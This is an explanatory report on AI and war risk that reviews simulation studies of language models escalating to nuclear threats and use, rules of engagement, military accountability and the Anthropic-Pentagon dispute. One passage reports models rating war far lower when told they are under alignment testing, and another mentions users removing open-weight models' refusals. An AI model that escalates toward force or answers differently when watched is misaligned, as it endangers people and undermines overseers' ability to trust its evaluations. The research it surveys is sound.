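The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another to an extreme comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

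The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that day before recovering most of the loss. In the futures market, the slide stopped after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. The crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. US prosecutors later said that fake orders from Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had contributed to it.

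Two navies with automated defences could get into a similar loop. One side's drones move closer to a ship to identify it. The ship's software treats the approach as preparation for an attack and jams the drones, whose software treats the jamming as the start of an attack. Each step could comply with its own side's rules, since neither side can test its software against the other's.

The comparison with markets understates the danger in some ways and overstates it in others. An exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel bad trades afterwards, but nobody has the authority to pause two hostile navies, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. However, trading programs interact millions of times a day, while hostile forces seldom meet at close range, and commanders can require a person's approval before anything fires. Waiting for approval adds little risk when a drone is loitering nearby,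 but it may lead to the loss of the ship when a missile is seconds away, so navies have used automatic defences against missiles for decades.

### Fear of losing nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's belief that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because they are hard to find. AI that searches satellite images and sonar recordings could make them easier to find. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can track a whole submarine fleet, but a government might act just because it fears that AI can.

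A state could make its nuclear weapons harder to destroy by dispersing them, letting local commanders fire them, or planning to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Each of these measures also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom, a base in Montana. Kempkey and colleagues, citing Scott Sagan's research, note that a single crew could have launched the missiles without authority because only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks.

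### Putting models in charge of imaginary countries

Most of the direct evidence about AI advice in a crisis comes from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

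Each country's score was the sum of points for its actions: −2 for a de-escalating step, 28 for a violent one and 60 for a nuclear one. All five models escalated early, and no model's score fell significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 even with no initial conflict. Nuclear attacks made up around 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions, and it once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." They made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude made none.

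The escalation score is a poor guide to danger. With no initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, although Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 did nothing violent. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, so its posturing added up to a higher score. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now long out of date.

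Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the version without an initial conflict to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, as a hard test. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent, to 2.76, and nuclear attacks fell from an average of 0.08 per country to none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

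Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's default behaviour can be changed. But they tested one model, with ten runs per change, and did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their goals. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less. And if a sentence in the instructions can make a model more cautious, an impatient commander could presumably add one that makes it less cautious.

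### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer and more adversarial game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each side, a fictional nuclear power based loosely on a Cold War superpower. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

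| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are out of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. The wins are against other models. At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95 percent of games. That figure probably overstates how often anyone fired a weapon, because it seems to include every action at or above that level, including threats of a strategic strike, which rank higher than tactical use.

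No model ever chose any of the eight options that offered a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The rules help to explain this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a big enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't count separately, so a player that cared only about winning had good reason to escalate. Still, the rules didn't make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing ground.

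GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a time limit. Payne suspects that safety training gives the model a high threshold for escalation that time pressure can overcome, but can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2 would have looked much safer in a test without a time limit than in a test with one, and real crises often come with ultimatums.

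Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war were accidents. Payne's software gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more extreme, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was unintended. These accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne assumed the accident rate rather than estimating it, but it illustrates how the risk from repeated brinkmanship adds up. Over ten nuclear-level actions, the chance of at least one accident is about 40 percent at the low end and 80 percent at the high end.

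### The nuclear benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) gave models far less freedom in how they answered and asked many more questions. It contains 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

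The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. On average, the models made a nuclear choice in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. For three models, including GPT-5.2, the rate rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible.

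The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation, though asking again takes little effort. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, because Google's Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

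Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but almost never chose to use a nuclear weapon in the benchmark. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a benchmark question gives it only one. Still, so large a gap suggests that the results depend on the situation at least as much as on the model. Multiple-choice questions also leave out some possible responses. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

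### From a simulated leader to a real command

A real leader has advisers, can telephone the enemy, and may have family in a target city. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to affect a nuclear crisis by summarising intelligence or drafting a list of options than by giving an order. None of these simulations tested whether reading such a list makes a leader more likely to choose force.

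*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts, who played the same war game in 48 teams. Players had to respond to a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats faced a US carrier group near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Not all the differences were escalatory. The models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon handle targeting.

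Lamparth and colleagues also had the models write out each team's discussion. The simulated advisers agreed with one another too easily, and describing them in the instructions as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who replaced a staff meeting with a simulated one would lose much of the disagreement that makes the meeting useful.

The models in that study are old, and the game had no nuclear options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in three geopolitical crises and a wildfire. In the first round, models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round of the three geopolitical crises, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random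 would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, and the models' second-round choices matched little more often than that. This doesn't mean the models chose worse, since other students might also have disagreed with these ones.

Models may also behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

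The models may have taken the sentence as a hint about which answer Chupilkin wanted, so the result doesn't prove deception. But it does mean that a reassuring score on an obvious safety test is little evidence of how the same model would advise a general. The simulations are more useful for finding ways things could go wrong, such as a deadline that removes a model's restraint, than for estimating how often they would.

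### How civilians and armed groups could start a war

Someone outside government can provoke a war. In February 1998, as the United States considered air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had helped them.

AI makes it easier to blame a cyberattack on the wrong party. Investigators have often treated an attack's skill and scale as evidence that a state was behind it, but Anthropic's account of criminals and Russian state hackers using similar methods suggests that this evidence is now less reliable. An attacker could also deliberately copy another country's methods. The victim's government can guard against this by waiting for better evidence, but that is hard while hospitals are shut and voters want a response.

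Disinformation can mislead leaders themselves. After gunmen from a Pakistan-based group attacked Mumbai in November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The caller did this without AI, and voice cloning now makes such a call much easier to fake. Kempkey and colleagues warn that synthetic media could be used to fabricate provocations and leave leaders less time to check them.

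Armed groups can also draw the states that support them, or the states they attack, into conflict. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two nuclear powers exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May. Kempkey and colleagues observe that rival great powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time. They consider the South China Sea even more dangerous. Chinese vessels regularly confront Philippine ones there, and the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States.

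### The conflict model, term by term

Kempkey and colleagues use a simple formula to work out how a smaller war could become one between great powers:

**P(great-power war | smaller war) = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)**

The right-hand side includes how often smaller wars happen, so the result is better read as the rate at which great-power wars arise this way than as the chance that a given small war will spread.

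The rate of smaller wars was already high before AI could have had much effect. Uppsala University counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data series began in 1946. About 5 percent of pairs of countries account for a disproportionate share of wars, so a global average understates the risk between those countries.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to raise the chance that great powers back opposite sides of a conflict, because drones and surveillance software let a patron help cheaply and deniably. In Sudan, at least six outside states already support one side or another.

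The escalation term is the chance that this involvement creates pressure for a direct clash. AI could raise it if an autonomous weapon hits a great power's forces by mistake, or if events move too quickly for diplomats to respond. But the deniability that makes involvement easier can also limit escalation. Russia fought in eastern Ukraine largely through proxies from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became far more serious when it invaded openly. Raising the involvement figure may therefore require lowering the escalation figure.

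During the Cold War, the two sides had a better chance of de-escalating in time because they had hotlines, hours to think, and some distance between patrons and the proxies who did the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to weaken these protections, although it could also improve them.

Small changes in this last term matter most when de-escalation usually works. Suppose five smaller wars begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in a fifth of them, and a tenth of those create serious pressure for a direct clash. If diplomats succeed 95 percent of the time, a great-power war starts this way about once in 200 years (5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year). If they succeed only 90 percent of the time, one starts about once in 100 years, the same increase that doubling the number of smaller wars would cause.

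A second formula covers indirect effects:

**P(great-power war | smaller war) = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes war**

The instability effect equals 1 if smaller wars do not affect relations between great powers, and more than 1 if they worsen those relations. Smaller wars could do this by spreading disinformation, leading countries to change patrons, or giving armies a place to test AI weapons that rivals then feel they must match. Kempkey and colleagues expect the effect to grow but are unsure whether the weapons tests will make war more likely. Cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, and an advantage for defenders tends to discourage war.

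These formulas help organise the argument but don't settle it, because Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers in most of the terms and don't model how the different paths to war affect one another. They say they don't estimate the risk of great-power war directly and so make no quantitative comparison. They conclude only that researchers shouldn't assume smaller wars matter far less. That conclusion can't be assigned neatly to either military or civilian AI, because the smaller wars in the model involve both armies and armed groups.

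### The case that AI can steady a crisis

AI could also give leaders better information and more time to use it. In October 1962, American analysts spotted Soviet missiles in spy-plane photographs of Cuba. Because they found the missiles early, President Kennedy had about a week to consider alternatives to an immediate air strike before he told the public. Software that searches images faster could provide such early warning more often. It could also compare satellite alarms with radar, as Petrov did, and do so in seconds.

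Better analysis can also help rivals check each other's promises. A government that can confirm its rival's troops have gone home has less reason to keep its own on alert. Outside groups can do some of this checking with commercial satellite images, which makes it harder for either side to invent an attack. Kempkey and colleagues point to content credentials, a technical standard that records the origin and edit history of an image or video. Credentials would help a ministry confirm that a recording is genuine, but a missing credential proves little while most genuine recordings lack one.

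Software that verifies an arms agreement can also help to break one. A program that counts a rival's mobile missiles by following them around the country can also be used to direct bombers to them. Inspectors who visit agreed sites on agreed dates can count weapons without tracking them, so some of the safest forms of verification may need the least AI. In early warning, the benefit of faster analysis depends on whether commanders use the minutes it saves to check the evidence or plan on responding sooner.

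### Who can start a war and who can fight one

In June 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old with a pistol, killed two people in Sarajevo. The war that followed killed millions because governments had armies, alliances and plans to mobilise quickly. Serbian officers had given Princip's group its weapons, so state and non-state action were hard to separate then as well.

AI could give many more people the means to provoke a state, through a faked call from a foreign minister or a cyberattack that appears to come from a rival. The chance that a provocation leads to war depends mostly on the state being provoked. If provocations became ten times as common, governments would have to become a tenth as likely to answer each one with war to keep the overall risk the same. Armed forces that use software to make decisions faster would instead become more likely to answer a provocation with war.

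A state can start a large war by itself, for example by acting on a false alarm from its own satellites, but a hacker or a militia can cause one only if a state responds.

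## Accountability and rules of engagement

A state's response to a provocation depends partly on how firmly it controls the people who hold its weapons. Armed forces have elaborate systems for controlling these people, and those systems are the main basis for the claim that armed forces use AI more safely than civilians do.

### The case for the chain of command

An army knows who its users are. A soldier who opens a targeting program has a rank, a security clearance and a commander, and the program can record what the soldier does. Soldiers train before they use a weapon, and they must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. Military lawyers review planned attacks.

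Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, lets prosecutors charge someone who negligently fails to perform a duty, even if that person meant no harm. An office worker who neglects a duty usually risks only being fired.

Bogosian argues in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that armies already treat killing as a procedure. In an artillery unit like the one Bogosian served in, an observer requests fire on a set of coordinates, a fire direction centre checks them for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crew fires. None of them weighs the morality of the whole act. Bogosian calls rules of engagement an algorithm that soldiers memorise. When innocent people die, blame often falls on the commander who had the wrong procedures in place, so software could take over one of the steps without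 changing who is responsible.

A commander's orders can change how a whole force behaves, but nobody could issue such orders to the users of a downloaded model. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses. The UN mission there attributed 596 civilian deaths that year to Afghan government and international forces, 28 percent fewer than the 828 in 2008, while the Taliban and its allies killed more civilians than before. McChrystal's order covered only half the year and can't account for the whole decline.

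### How rules of engagement work

Rules of engagement specify when, where, against whom and how a military may use force. They combine the laws of war with policy, so they can be stricter than the law but can't permit what it forbids. In the United States, the defense secretary approves a standing set, and commanders request additions for particular missions. Each headquarters passes the rules down in its orders and may tighten them, but it needs permission from above to loosen them. Infantry soldiers may receive a short version on a pocket card. A soldier who breaks the rules has disobeyed an order and can face anything from a reprimand to a court-martial.

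US targeting has six phases. To illustrate them, suppose a militia is launching drones at an American base from a warehouse in a nearby town. In this example, the rules of engagement let a colonel approve an attack if planners expect no civilian deaths, and a general approve one if they expect up to five. Washington decides on any attack expected to kill more civilians than that.

1. The commander sets the objective, which is to stop the drone attacks. The rules name the militia as a hostile force, so troops may attack it without waiting for it to fire first.
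2. Analysts confirm that the militia still uses the warehouse and that it is not on the list of places forces must not strike.
3. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A large bomb at noon would probably kill eight people in the bakery next door. A small one at three in the morning would probably kill one, a night watchman.
4. A lawyer advises on whether that death would be excessive for the military gain. The colonel can't approve an attack with one expected death, so the request goes to the general, who approves it.
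5. A pilot flies the mission. If a family is sleeping in the yard, the pilot must hold fire and report back.
6. Staff study what the bomb hit and whether it killed anyone they had not expected.

If the colonel's limit were one expected civilian death instead of none, the request would never reach the general, even though the law and the software would be the same. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve attacks that planners expected to kill more than about 30 civilians.

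The phases also depend on one another. In Just Security's view, the strike on the school at Minab went wrong in the second phase, where staff are supposed to check a target's current status instead of accepting its label in a database. A lawyer who reviews the same wrong label two phases later has no reason to object.

### Reviewing weapons in advance

Armed forces also check weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. The treaty doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and few have shown that they conduct reviews systematically.

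The duty to review new weapons is hard to apply to AI. A reviewer can approve a type of artillery shell once because next year's shells will behave the same way, but a new version of a model may behave differently. It is also unclear whether a program that recommends targets counts as a weapon, even though it may have more influence than any missile on who is killed.

At a July 2026 hearing, US government lawyers defending the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If they are right, the problem affects the legal review of every vendor's model.

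The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt from it, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

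That version may soon be replaced, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to the whole software-driven kill chain, which would include systems the current wording leaves out. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a hurried rewrite would shorten testing and leave commanders less room for judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but the version on the Pentagon's directives website is still the one from 2023.

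### Whether the rules bind software

Soldiers follow rules because they understand them and may go to prison for breaking them. The threat of prison doesn't deter a program, so engineers have to build the rules into a weapon or write them into a model's instructions. Built-in rules can be more dependable than soldiers, who may panic or want revenge. Written instructions are less dependable than built-in rules, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

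| Rule | What software would have to check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do not strike protected places | Coordinates against a list | The list omits a school |
| Stay within a set area and period | Position and time | An enemy fakes the navigation signal |
| Attack only one type of target, such as an air-defence radar | The radar's signal or shape | A decoy, or a similar civilian device |
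| Spare people who surrender | Their gestures, weapons and intentions | A feigned surrender, or a wounded person who can't signal |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm | Expected deaths and the attack's military value | The two have no common unit |

The first three rules are fairly easy to code if the data are good, but surrender needs judgement. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at a small American drone that was finding targets for a battleship's guns. The people watching the video understood that the soldiers were surrendering, but a program trained only to find soldiers and rifles might have marked them as targets. A current model could probably describe the scene correctly, but it would still have to judge whether the surrender was genuine. Even then, a small explosive drone with a nearly empty battery can't take prisoners.

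Proportionality is even harder for software to judge. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that a strike on a radar would kill four people, but whether the radar is worth four lives depends on what it protects and what else the commander could do. An engineer could enter a maximum number of deaths, but whoever chose the number would be judging every attack in advance, without knowing the circumstances. Israeli officers described such a limit in Gaza, of 15 or 20 bystanders, and a computer could have applied it perfectly and still produced terrible results.

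### Who answers for a mistake

An accountability gap exists when no person or body answers for a serious harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons would create one. He held that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. He considered an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned that it might choose badly. The commander who sent it can't fairly be blamed for a choice they could neither predict nor control. The machine made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Since nobody can be held responsible, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

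The usual reply is that the commander chose to send an unpredictable weapon and can answer for that choice, as the owner of a vicious dog answers for letting it loose. Bogosian would also blame engineers who set the wrong procedures. This argument works well if the commander had reason to think the weapon unreliable, but less well if the weapon failed in a way nobody had seen before, after years of smooth testing.

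A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether or not it can find an individual at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes had shot down in 1988. The payment was part of a settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, and the United States admitted no legal liability. Some relatives had also sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

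The Minab case shows that an accountability gap can arise without any autonomous weapon. Many people contributed to the mistake, and a prosecutor would need to find one who had a particular duty and neglected it. Just Security considers Article 92 the most realistic route to prosecution, but says the article covers only uniformed service members. It would not apply to Palantir's employees or the civilian officials who cut the review teams.

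Lawyers disagree about whether anyone could be guilty of a war crime. Just Security argues that the crime requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo thinks that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that staff knowingly accepted the risk. This disagreement will matter more as armies rely on AI, because people who leave target checks to software will seldom have the knowledge that a prosecutor must prove.

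Responsibility can also depend on technical details that outsiders can't see. Bo wrote in March 2026 that targeting platforms have functions to flag old data, and that failing to configure them properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. But if Maven lacked the check that some staff expected, as later reporting suggests, more of the blame belongs with whoever let them rely on it.

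### After Kabul and Minab

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. The military decided that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another attack. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, described the strike as "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted its mistake only after the New York Times investigated.

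An Air Force general who reviewed the strike found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody. The military had disciplined 16 people, including a general, after its 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, but brought no criminal charges.

Courts-martial deal more firmly with soldiers who kill on purpose. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who murdered 16 Afghan villagers in 2012, received a life sentence without parole. Politicians can undo such judgments, as President Trump did in 2019 when he pardoned Clint Lorance, a lieutenant convicted by court-martial of murdering two Afghans. Still, the record suggests that military justice restrains deliberate crimes by individual soldiers much better than mistakes that many people share, and AI-assisted targeting is likely to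 produce more such mistakes.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the Minab school strike that the United States was responsible. Trump initially blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. As late as 24 June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, has promised Congress transparency, but it is unclear how much of the report the public will see.

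The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime but can't prosecute anyone, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Just Security reports that the school began calling parents to collect their children after the first missile hit. It counts three missiles, while later reporting counts two. The unpublished report could settle whether anyone reassessed the target before the next missile arrived, which bears on individual guilt. Only the military's own records can show this.

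### Rules that leaders can change

Rules of engagement restrain an army only as far as its leaders want them to. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Hegseth had eased limits on air strikes and special-forces raids outside conventional war zones, which gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. The same month he removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. That September he told generals that US forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

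In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs through the Caribbean. The United States had previously stopped such boats and arrested their crews. The administration declared that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a position many legal scholars reject. Forces with the same training and discipline as before followed the new rule about whom to kill as reliably as they had followed the old one.

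The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on targeting in April 2026, without telling the public. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document describes future systems in which AI would start actions and humans would monitor them, whereas humans start them now. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm. It also says that relying only on AI would require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

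Companies can also easily loosen their own rules. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on military use from its usage policy. But a company that relaxes its policy still has to obey laws it did not write.

### How civilians answer for harm

Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. Victims can sue the attacker and, with more difficulty, the company that made the model. Armed forces face far fewer such suits, and US courts dismissed those brought by families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which a US Navy ship shot down in 1988.

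New laws add duties for the largest developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is small for a company of that size, so the duty to disclose will probably matter more.

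Some of the newest oversight comes from the Trump administration's AI accord. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance a month later, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

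On 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on the claim. By the time of the suit, outside investigators had also published a detailed account of the accident, which killed nobody, whereas the official investigation of the far deadlier strike on Minab remains unpublished.

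Civilian laws often exempt the military. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Software that ranks people as targets for an air strike is therefore exempt from the duties the Act sets for software that ranks job applicants. The Act's stated reasons are that security is the responsibility of national governments and that the laws of war are a better framework for military AI. This reasoning is less reassuring because states do not regularly publish their weapons reviews and investigations.

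Civilian accountability fails when nobody can identify the user, as when an attacker works through stolen access keys. It also fails when the user is in another country. After Anthropic closed the accounts of the weapons developers in northern Yemen, an American company or court could do little more to them.

People can use open-weight models without even having an account with a provider. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate companies that develop large models, so they do little about someone who later removes a model's refusals. These laws deter big companies with assets and reputations to lose more than they deter the people most determined to do harm. In military use, an army can at least identify the soldier who fired.

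### Whether a supplier can limit an army

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company can set limits that the government has not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of how it began. Anthropic's terms for defence work already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to honour them.

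In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to concede, or he would either exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

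Trump and Hegseth insulted Anthropic and accused it of trying to dictate how the military fights, but there is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, the rules for American forces would depend on which product a unit used. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

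Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. This also raised a practical worry, because an officer with a drone swarm minutes away can't wait for the company to answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

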